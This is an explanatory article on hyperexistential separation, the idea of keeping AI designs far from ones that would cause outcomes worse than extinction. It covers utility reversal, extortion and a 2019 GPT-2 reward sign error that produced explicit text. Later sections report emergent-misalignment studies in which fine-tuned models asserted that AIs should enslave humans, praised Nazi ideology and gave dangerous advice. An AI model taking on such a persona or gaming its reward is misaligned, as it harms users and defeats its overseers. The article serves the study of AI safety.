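# Hyperexistential Separation: Designing AI Values Whose Worst Outcome Is Not Extreme Suffering

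## Utility functions, threats and outcomes worse than extinction

Hyperexistential separation is the principle that designers should keep any powerful AI system far, in the space of possible designs, from every system that would bring about something worse than human extinction. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in an article on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. An AI that fully represents what people value also implicitly represents what they would find worst. An error that reversed its goal would make it pursue that outcome, and an extortionist would know what to threaten. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as leaving extreme negatives out of an AI's values, ranking a harmless dummy outcome lowest, or adding a goal that draws threats away from the things people care about. Comparing these remedies requires some decision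 theory and game theory.

### How a utility function ranks outcomes

A utility function gives every outcome a number. An agent that acts on it picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. Let V be the function that captures what people truly value, and U the function an AI acts on. The two may differ, by design or by accident.

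Suppose only four outcomes are possible: a flourishing world, where a large population lives well; the present world, continued; an empty world, where nobody is alive and nothing of value remains; and a world of torture, where a large population lives in extreme and lasting pain. The first column of numbers below is one possible V, and the other three alter it by simple arithmetic. The last row is a gamble with a 40% chance of the flourishing world, a 40% chance of the empty world and a 20% chance of the world of torture.

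| Outcome | V | V + 100 | (V + 100) ÷ 2 | −V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 100 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Present world | 10 | 110 | 55 | −10 |
| Empty world | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| World of torture | −100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The gamble (expected utility) | 20 | 120 | 60 | −20 |

In the standard account, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, utilities represent a person's choices among gambles. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains how to assign them. Two outcomes are given arbitrary numbers, here 0 for the empty world and 100 for the flourishing one. The next step is to find the gamble between them that the person considers exactly as good as having the present world for certain. If that gamble has a 10% chance of flourishing and a 90% chance of emptiness, the present world has utility 10.

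The world of torture lies below both anchors, so one measures its utility by finding the gamble between flourishing and torture that the person considers exactly as good as a guaranteed empty world. If that gamble has even odds, torture has a utility of −100, because half of 100 and half of −100 add up to 0. If the person needs a 99% chance of flourishing to accept a 1% chance of torture, its utility is −9,900. Two people with these utilities would make very different choices under uncertainty, but the difference would not be visible in a ranking alone, since both place torture last.

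A third person might refuse the gamble at any odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem only for preferences that meet certain conditions, including continuity. Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer some gamble between A and C to B. Anyone who prefers the empty world to every gamble that includes torture, however small its probability, violates this condition, and no finite utility for the world of torture can represent their preferences. The four-outcome example does not cover such people.

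### Rescaling and reversal

Schwarz compares utility to temperature because both are measured on scales with an arbitrary unit and zero. For example, 20 degrees is "twice" 10 degrees in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

The table shows this with an agent that can either leave the present world alone or take the gamble. On V, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 and the present world is worth 10, so the agent gambles. Adding 100 to every number changes these values to 120 and 110, and then halving them gives 60 and 55, so the agent still gambles in both cases. In general, if U = aV + b, the gap in expected utility between any two options under U is a times the gap under V, because b cancels. As long as a is positive, the same option is better under both.

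Two of those three columns contain no negative numbers, although the agent behaves identically under each. "Negative utility" therefore has no meaning without a reference point. In *Better Futures*, Forethought's essay series on how good the long-run future could be, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill set guaranteed extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. These two points fix the whole scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. If the flourishing world is the best feasible one, the four outcomes become 1, 0.1, 0 and −1. A negative number then means that the outcome is worse than extinction, which remains true on any scale that preserves the ranking.

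Multiplying by −1, by contrast, reverses every preference, because the gap between any two options changes sign. The gamble is now worth −20 against −10 for the present world, so the agent declines it. An agent powerful enough to choose freely among the four outcomes would pick the flourishing world under V and the world of torture under −V. Rescaling first does not help, since reversing the column V + 100 gives −200, −110, −100 and 0, with torture still highest. Writing all of an AI's values as positive numbers would therefore not change what the reversed system would pursue, and only a change to the ranking itself could do so.

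### Outcomes worse than extinction

Ranking the world of torture below the empty one is a moral judgement, though people commonly make similar judgements about individual lives. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority of whom rated relying on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients were imagining these conditions, and people may adapt to them better than they expect. They consider the choice of some people to undergo euthanasia where it is legal to be stronger evidence.

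They extend the idea from one life to a civilisation with a simple tally, in which a mostly happy life counts +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0. A world is then worse than an empty one whenever unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. Many moral views give suffering more weight than this, and on some of them no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture.

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) instead defines it by suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and could influence. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the term hyperexistential risk for a risk of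 any outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of something worthless. Unlike the s-risk definitions, this one uses extinction as its comparison point, which the empty world at 0 represents in the four-outcome example.

The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk by their definition, but if happy and unhappy lives count equally, that future is far better than extinction. It would be worse only if one unhappy life counted for more than ten billion happy ones. A small surviving population that lived in misery until it died out, on the other hand, might be worse than extinction without reaching an astronomical scale. Both terms differ from the older and broader "existential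 risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk of annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. His definition covers both painless extinction and endless extreme suffering.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a side effect of some large project. Natural ones arise without any agent's intervention, and agential ones involve someone inflicting harm on purpose. Factory farming is a familiar model for the incidental kind. An AI might similarly run vast numbers of suffering minds because they were useful to it, even if it had no description of what people dread. Hyperexistential separation bears mainly on the agential kind, in which an agent seeks out a terrible outcome because of its place in a ranking.

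### Threats, warnings and offers

In *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, part of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat by the preferences of the person making it. The threatener says that if the other party acts in a certain way, he will do something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway and is only passing on true information. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat.

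Carrying out a threat goes against the threatener's own interest, so the target has a reason to doubt it. Schelling's example is a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room unless somebody closes the window. Nobody will believe the threat unless the speaker has left himself no choice. He might do this by making retreat impossible, like a driver who approaches a crossing too fast to stop, or by giving the final decision to someone who would want to carry out the threat.

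Tobias Baumann gives an example of a threat in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, he ends up with $9,000 and she with $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. Her demand is a threat because, after a refusal, she would do better to leave the button alone and keep her $10,000. If pressing the button earned her $500 instead, she would want to press it after a refusal, and she would be giving Bob a warning.

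Schelling's condition does not by itself separate threats from offers, since a seller who promises to hand over a car in return for payment is also promising to do something she would not otherwise do. Schelling regards threats and promises as aspects of a single tactic, conditional self-commitment, and says they can be told apart in simple cases by looking at the other party's interest. The difference is what happens if the other party refuses. If Bob declines to buy Alice's car, he is where he would have been had she never approached him, but if he declines to pay her to leave the button alone, he may lose everything.

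This comparison needs a baseline, a description of how things would have gone without the proposal, and philosophers have found the baseline hard to pin down. Kiener, in *Coercion*, recounts the best-known difficulty, from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Baumann suggests that the baseline should be what each party would have done if it were maximising its own utility, but he admits that this gives odd results too. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would technically be extortion against a pure egoist.

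These puzzles make little difference in the cases most relevant here. A proposal to create a world of torture unless the target complies is a threat on either of Nozick's baselines, since such a world is neither expected nor permissible. Schelling's condition matters more, because it classes a proposal from someone who would enjoy causing the harm as a warning rather than a threat. Changing the target's values might redirect a threat, but it would not stop a party that wants the harm for its own sake.

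The threatened harm also does not have to fall on the target. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in Moorhouse and MacAskill's series, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can extract resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Someone can therefore threaten an AI that cannot feel pain, as long as the AI acts on a utility function and the threatener can lower that function's value.

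### Two routes to the worst outcome

Suppose designers succeed in giving an AI the function V, which ranks all four outcomes correctly. Yudkowsky points to two ways the lowest-ranked outcome could happen.

One route to such an outcome is corruption of the AI's goal. A programming mistake, a hardware fault or deliberate tampering turns U into −V, and the system then works towards a world of torture as capably as it would have worked towards a flourishing one. This can happen without an enemy, but it requires an AI powerful enough to reshape the world and a rather specific kind of error.

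The other route leaves the AI's goal intact and requires a second powerful party. An agent acting on V would give up more to avoid the world of torture than to avoid anything else, so an extortionist who knows V knows that threatening torture gives the most leverage. An AI in charge of a flourishing world would lose 100 points if an extortionist replaced it with an empty one, and 200 if the replacement were the world of torture. For the person who put torture at −9,900, the loss from torture would be 10,000. The extortionist may not want anyone to suffer and may threaten torture only because V ranks it last. If the AI refuses and the extortionist follows through, the people in that world suffer as much as they would have under a reversed goal.

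## The principle of hyperexistential separation

Yudkowsky turned these two routes into a rule for designers in an article for Arbital, a website of explanatory pages on mathematics and AI alignment. The article, which he last edited in December 2017, concerns the first generation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. He assumes that its builders will not be certain that their methods work. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* lists the rule alongside other broad principles. One of these is that designers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. Yudkowsky gave separation its own entry because it did not seem to reduce to any other principle.

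Design space is the collection of all the systems that someone could build, arranged so that similar systems lie close together. In those terms, his argument runs:

1. An AI that maximises V is close in design space to one that maximises −V.
2. If an AI maximises V and is open to extortion, the lowest point of V is the most effective threat against it.
3. Outcomes worse than extinction are a narrow target, which few designs would hit.
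4. Designers can therefore stay well away from such outcomes at modest cost, and they should.

Yudkowsky thinks it is dangerous to put an explicit copy of V into an early AGI if its designers are unsure either that they have aligned it with V or that it would resist extortion. His argument does not assume that disaster is likely, and it applies however well the AGI would behave if nothing went wrong.

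### Shalt-not backfire

Yudkowsky sees the danger as a special case of what he calls "shalt-not backfire". When designers describe a bad outcome to a system so that it will avoid it, they move the design closer to one that produces that outcome.

Suppose a kitchen robot cooks for a guest with a peanut allergy. If its owner forbids peanuts, the robot must be able to recognise peanuts and predict which dishes contain them. If a mistake reverses the rule, the robot can use that knowledge to put peanuts in every meal. If the owner instead gives the robot a list of ten approved dishes, the same mistake makes it cook anything that is not on the list. Some of those dishes may contain peanuts, but only by chance.

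An AI that maximises V resembles the robot with the forbidden ingredient. To rank the world of torture last and reliably steer away from it, the AI needs an accurate idea of what torture is and which actions lead to it. Yudkowsky made this point more directly in a 2022 list of safety principles for an AI with one limited job. He wrote the list for an online novel with characters from an invented world, dath ilan (Yudkowsky, 2022, *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*). The list, reproduced in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, includes "design-space anti-optimization separation". He writes that an AI that maximises people's true utility function already has the knowledge to minimise it and "lacks only the putative desire".

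One reader of Yudkowsky's article doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. The reader argued that value is mostly relative, so finding out whether someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. Yudkowsky reasons similarly that a system with enough information to identify all of V has enough to identify its lowest points, and he concludes that an early AGI should not have the general goal of learning human values. The principle therefore rules out alignment approaches that give an early AGI this goal, leaving AIs that do limited tasks and need to know much less.

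### Why extinction gets different treatment

Yudkowsky does not also ask for distance from extinction, although the same reasoning might seem to require it, because he thinks it is impossible. In his view, an AGI powerful enough to do anything pivotal would destroy the world if someone removed its internal limiters, so its builders are close to catastrophe as soon as they have it.

He compares this with a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and shows 34. A calculator that shows −34 is very close to it in design space, but nobody worries much about that, and engineers just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He suggests that preventing errors is plausibly also the best anyone can do about ordinary existential catastrophes, since designs that would cause them fill a large part of the space around any useful AGI. Designers can only try to control the system's behaviour tightly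 enough that it never enters a neighbouring region.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that designers lose control of an AGI, and that 1 in 1,000 such failures ends in something worse than extinction. The overall risk of that outcome is then 1 in 100,000. Careful engineering reduces the chance of losing control, while separation reduces the share of failures that end worse than extinction. The share that end in extinction is high whatever the design, as long as the AGI is powerful, so designers can reduce that risk only by keeping control.

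Yudkowsky describes separation as a kind of "Murphy-proofing", after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Designers will try hard to prevent errors, but any errors they make are likely to produce a design close to the intended one, so it matters what those nearby designs would do.

### What makes two designs close

The article gives no measure of distance. The simplest candidate is the number of bits that would have to change. If a program stores the direction of its goal in one bit, V and −V are one bit apart, and a cosmic ray that flips that bit could switch the program from V to −V. But this number depends on details unrelated to values. Error-correcting memory, which repairs altered bits, would increase the distance between the two goals without changing either of them.

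It makes more sense to count the information someone would have to add to turn one goal into another. Turning V into −V takes almost none, while turning a goal that contains no description of torture into −V takes all the information about human values that the goal lacks. Yudkowsky proposes a similar test, in which a safe design is one where no "simple negative miracle" leads to a fate worse than death. Such miracles include flipping the sign of U, or removing some part of U and then flipping the sign of the rest.

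Human mistakes give a different measure, because people do not make errors at random. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. Hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff if it was real. Charles Delavan, who worked for the campaign, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the account. The correct answer or gibberish would have been harmless, but an answer two letters away from the correct one was a disaster. Tomasik recalls making similar sign errors in college physics. For AI, he suggests sanity checks and having independent teams each specify the utility function.

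The chance that a mistake reverses an AI's goal also depends on how the AI gets its goal. A participant in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argued that a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the opposite of the intended objective would probably fail to learn anything, and its developers would notice. The error would be more serious if developers inserted a goal into a system that already knew a lot about the world, but the participant doubted that they would build AGI this way. Language models fall between these two cases, since their developers first train them on large amounts of text and then train them further towards preferred behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-2 could already write fluent English when a sign error in this later stage began to reward the output its developers least wanted.

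A third possible measure is the effort an adversary would need. By this measure, separation protects better against extortion than against sabotage. A saboteur with the skill to retrain the AI could supply the missing description of torture himself, since people's worst fears are well known. An extortionist does not alter the AI and only needs to know which outcome it would concede the most to prevent. If U ranks torture no lower than extinction, the AI would not concede more to prevent torture than to prevent extinction, however much the extortionist knows about human suffering. He could still make the threat to the AI's owners, who would care about preventing torture.

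Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar difficulty in his comments on Yudkowsky's list. He sees a deep difference between AIs that keep people informed and in control and AIs that do not, but he did not think anyone could write down a topology, a mathematical account of which things are near which, that separates the two kinds of behaviour. If nobody can do this for the difference that alignment researchers care about most, probably nobody can define an exact distance between V-like designs and torture-seeking ones either.

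Designers may not need a precise measure of how far an AGI is from −V. An AGI that contains V explicitly is nearer to −V than one with no information about fates worse than death, whether distance is measured by how much information must be added, how plausible the necessary mistakes are, or how much effort a saboteur would need. This comparison is enough to choose between two otherwise equally good designs, but it does not show how much safety a designer would gain by giving something up.

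### How narrow the target is

Yudkowsky argues that most simple utility functions would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in ways that merely kill everyone. As an example of a fate worse than death, he cites Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torment them. Such an AI has to want or identify particular regions of very low value, and there are far fewer ways to do that than to cause extinction. He writes that hyperexistential catastrophes are narrow special cases, "or at least it seems this way and ...".

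Another participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* took the argument further, saying that a reversed AI could minimise human values only if it had a correct description of them and could optimise well. Without the description, it would just use people as fuel and building material. Everything about the AI would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit, so this participant thought the probability of such a catastrophe was close to zero.

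That argument would hold if people built AIs at random, but alignment researchers are trying to make everything nearly perfect. The better they do, the more of the remaining failures will be AIs with a good description of human values and something wrong with how they use it. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*, an essay by a former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that progress in alignment could shift failures towards near misses in this way. It recommends hyperexistential separation by name for advanced AI, but adds that designers would first need to understand how such systems work inside, and that it may be too early for that. Extortion is not random either. An extortionist looks for the lowest point of V, so it does not help that that point is hard to hit by accident.

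There is also incidental suffering, which nobody aims at. Sotala and Gloor argue that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity, which suggests that such suffering is not a narrow target. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes one way it could happen. An AI that needs to predict people might model them in such detail that the models are conscious. It could run many models of each living person and delete them afterward. Even mundane problems could lead to this, because understanding the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

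An AI with benevolent goals could also cause such suffering. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill the reachable universe with happy minds but has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is, so it creates enormous numbers of people with severe depression or schizophrenia. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that the AI doesn't need to misunderstand anyone, because an AI faithful to society's present values could lock in their moral blind spots.

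Any of these futures might be worse than extinction, and would then be hyperexistential by Yudkowsky's definition. But his narrow-target argument for avoiding hyperexistential outcomes does not cover all of them. Yudkowsky could reply that suffering as a by-product would usually be much less concentrated than suffering that an AI tried to maximise. Tomasik expects suffering to be vastly less dense among the misconfigured minds than after a sign flip. If so, the argument still holds for the very worst outcomes, and suffering as a by-product calls for a different precaution, such as building an AI that does not model other minds in detail.

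These precautions may conflict. In the Arbital page's discussion, Christiano suggested that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could have preferences about its own thinking, and that even a primitive understanding of a person's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would need an extremely advanced understanding to judge such questions accurately, and that it might create suffering minds while acquiring it. If Christiano is right, an AI with no information about fates worse than death also lacks the information that would stop it from causing them by accident.

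### What a tiny probability is worth

If the target is narrow and the probability of hitting it is minute, how much should designers give up to reduce that probability further? In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000 after hearing the counterarguments. Another gave less than a 1 in a million chance that an AI trained on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed.

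The utilities from the four-outcome example determine how much chance of flourishing is worth giving up to remove a given risk of torture. Suppose that separation would turn a world of torture into an empty one but lower the chance of reaching the flourishing world. Someone who puts torture at −100 would give up at most a 1 in a million chance of flourishing to remove a 1 in a million risk of torture. The person who puts torture at −9,900 would give up about 1 in 10,000 to remove the same risk, and about 1 in 300 to remove a risk of 1 in 30,000. If separation made the AI one percentage point less likely to succeed, even this person would reject it unless the risk of torture were above roughly 1 in 10,000. Anyone who refuses every gamble that includes torture would accept any reduction in the chance of flourishing to remove the risk.

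Many people distrust such calculations because almost any imagined harm can dominate them if it is large enough. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens an absurdly large harm unless the victim hands over a few dollars. The participant who put the probability below 1 in a million would not pay such a mugger, and thought it wrong to act on a number that only reflects unease about naming a smaller one. Someone else answered that their own estimate had a concrete basis, since a sign error had already affected an important system at a major AI company. Another reply was that people are right to refuse muggers because paying encourages threats, but that this is no reason to ignore an accidental bug.

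The appeal to a real incident seems the stronger of these replies. The GPT-2 incident shows that sign errors do happen, so the estimate has some basis. But the incident provides little evidence about whether such an error could go unnoticed in an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Reducing Suffering gives a calculation in which a tiny probability matters for a less exotic reason. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while one whose values were reversed would create as much suffering as possible. If the chance of a reversal is above 1 in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that such concern is harmful overall. But the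 calculation shows why people whose main aim is to prevent suffering might want an AI with no explicit representation of it.

Yudkowsky does not want the AI to reason about tiny probabilities in this way. In *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, the AI raises an alarm when an event with a probability below 1 in a million still seems important enough to affect its plans. Its utilities run from 0 to 1, and the outcomes it normally deals with must cover most of that range. This requirement leaves little room for an extreme outcome to count as much worse than an ordinary failure, which rescaling alone would not achieve. This weakens threats, but a reversed AI would still aim for the lowest point of the utility function.

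The drawbacks of separation depend partly on what the AI is for. Checking code for sign errors takes little effort, but it leaves the design as close to −V as before. Keeping fates worse than death out of the AI's values has greater drawbacks. A reader of Yudkowsky's article pointed out that such an AI would be indifferent between an existential catastrophe and a hyperexistential one if it ever had to choose, and would not help a severely ill person who begged to die. The reader accepted that how much this matters depends on how often such choices arise. They should be rare for the kind of AGI Yudkowsky had in mind, which does one bounded job and then stops, but an AI that governed a whole civilisation would face them constantly.

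## How a goal can turn into its opposite

Separation has drawbacks, so its value depends on how easily an AI's goal can turn into something close to its opposite. This happened in an OpenAI training run in 2019. Since 2025, researchers have also found that training a language model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. Neither case was close to a world of torture, but they give some idea of which errors bring a design close to −V.

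### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds a "near miss". He uses the name SignFlip for the reversal of V into −V, and MisconfiguredMinds for the universe of accidentally depressed or schizophrenic minds.

Suffering would be much denser in SignFlip than in MisconfiguredMinds because the AI would use every unit of matter and energy to produce as much suffering as possible. It would look for minds that suffer more intensely or need less matter and energy to run, and it would alter any that suffered less than they could. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI has no reason to increase suffering, and some of the minds might be fairly content.

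In SignFlip, a more accurate copy of V also does more damage because it brings the AI closer to the true minimum. People with unusual moral views might therefore do harm by spreading them. If campaigners persuade humanity that insects matter and the AI's copy of V includes this concern, a sign flip adds astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches. Something similar could happen in MisconfiguredMinds, though only because some minds take less computing power to simulate than others. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Someone who counts a cow's experience as a tenth of a person's would then see 2.8 times as much suffering in a universe of misconfigured cows as in one of misconfigured people. The safest values to give an AI therefore depend partly on which error its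 designers expect.

### Near misses and alignment research

Tomasik thinks near-miss risk follows something like a Laffer curve, the economists' idea that a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, a powerful AI might end up making paperclips, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero because nobody had aimed at human values. Perfect alignment research would also bring the risk to zero. The risk peaks at an unknown point between these extremes, so whether a little more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

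Research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss. Suppose an AI has a chance *d* of ending up with an accurate description of human values, and an AI with such a description has a chance *e* of using it wrongly. The risk of a near miss is then *d* × *e*. If research raises *d* from 20% to 60% while *e* stays at 10%, the risk rises from 2% to 6%. If further research then cuts *e* to 1%, the risk falls to 0.6%. On this model, the kind of research matters more than the amount. Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion, and suggests that people who worry about near misses should promote work on avoiding them, including Yudkowsky's principle, instead of trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

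The curve shows only near-miss risk, and Tomasik warns against reading it as a curve of total suffering. A paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating people or animals in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful to it. A MisconfiguredMinds AI might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony. It might also misunderstand what sentience is and create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near-miss AIs are worse overall than paperclip maximisers or aligned AIs. His main reason for thinking they might be is that cases like SignFlip could be bad enough to dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely.

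### The GPT-2 sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real sign flip on a small scale. The researchers wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 24. Paid labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which text labellers will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make GPT-2 write text that scored well.

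A high score was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained a model on a similar reward and nothing else, it continued every passage in their published samples with the same meaningless string of words, which an automatic judge of sentiment rated 99.97% positive. They therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model's English:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it, and π is the probability that the model in training would write it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A continuation that training has made 100 times more likely loses about 4.6β points, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

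Then a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. With the reward flipped, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

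OpenAI has not published the faulty code. A forum user called Writer, who helped script a video about the incident, thinks somebody may have deleted a minus sign, reversing the sign of a variable that the program used in both the penalty and the total. The table below compares this with other possible errors, and K stands for log(π/ρ).

| Version of the code | What it rewards | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
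| As intended | r − βK | Fluent and cheerful |
| Penalty missing | r | Gibberish with a very high score |
| Total reversed | −r + βK | Usually gibberish |
| Total and penalty both reversed | −r − βK | Fluent and sexually explicit |

Reversing the sign of the total turns the penalty into a bonus for text that the original GPT-2 would almost never have written, and nearly all such text is gibberish. If the penalty's own sign is also reversed, the two reversals cancel. Only the human judgements then have the wrong sign, and the penalty still keeps the model's English fluent.

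A single mistake would probably have been harmless here, but the two together were not. A bug that damages an AI's competence along with its goal leaves it unable to do much, and its developers are likely to notice. The dangerous bugs reverse the goal but leave competence intact. In an AI with an explicit copy of V, such a bug would reverse V without affecting the AI's understanding of the world or its ability to plan. Ordinary testing may even select for such bugs, because tests are good at catching systems that do not work.

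The incident is also an example of what Yudkowsky calls shalt-not backfire. The reward model learned from comparisons, each of which raised the score of the text the labeller chose relative to the three rejected. If labellers never choose a certain kind of text, its score keeps falling. A flat ban on explicit text was therefore enough to put it near the bottom, even though nobody had to decide that it was the worst possible output. Without the ban, the reversed model would presumably have written something gloomy. The outcome was fairly mild because r captured only a few instructions about short pieces of fiction, and not everything that people dread.

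### Language models after training

The reward that trains a language model has a sign that someone can flip. But the trained model consists of weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains its goal. It is unclear whether such a system has an opposite.

In early 2025, researchers found what looked like a case of this. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any explanation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.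 It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave users dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The control experiments suggest that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models with no safety training were also susceptible, so the effect is not just safety training wearing off.

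The effect does not depend on code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in an experiment that resembles a sign flip in one subject. They trained some copies of a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded accurate answers, and others with one that rewarded inaccurate answers. The copies rewarded for inaccurate answers became misaligned on unrelated questions too. A grade carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

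### Persona directions

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each tied to a direction in the space of possible activations. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after bad fine-tuning, then found the ten of these that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they pushed the original GPT-4o's activations in that feature's direction, it gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Pushing a misaligned model's activations in the opposite direction suppressed its misbehaviour.

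One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning it on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. These characters also behave badly in other ways. Some copies of o3-mini trained on bad answers mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

Two studies from 2026 support this account. In one, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

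In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona before any bad training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same replies twice, with the speaker described once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences found in four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions. When he blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result comes from a single model, and the blocking also stopped it from learning the bad advice itself, so the method does not cleanly separate learning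 the advice from becoming broadly misaligned.

Other researchers dispute how much a persona explains. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers became less malicious as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that the effects of fine-tuning spread from the training data and fade with distance, and that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a generally evil character.

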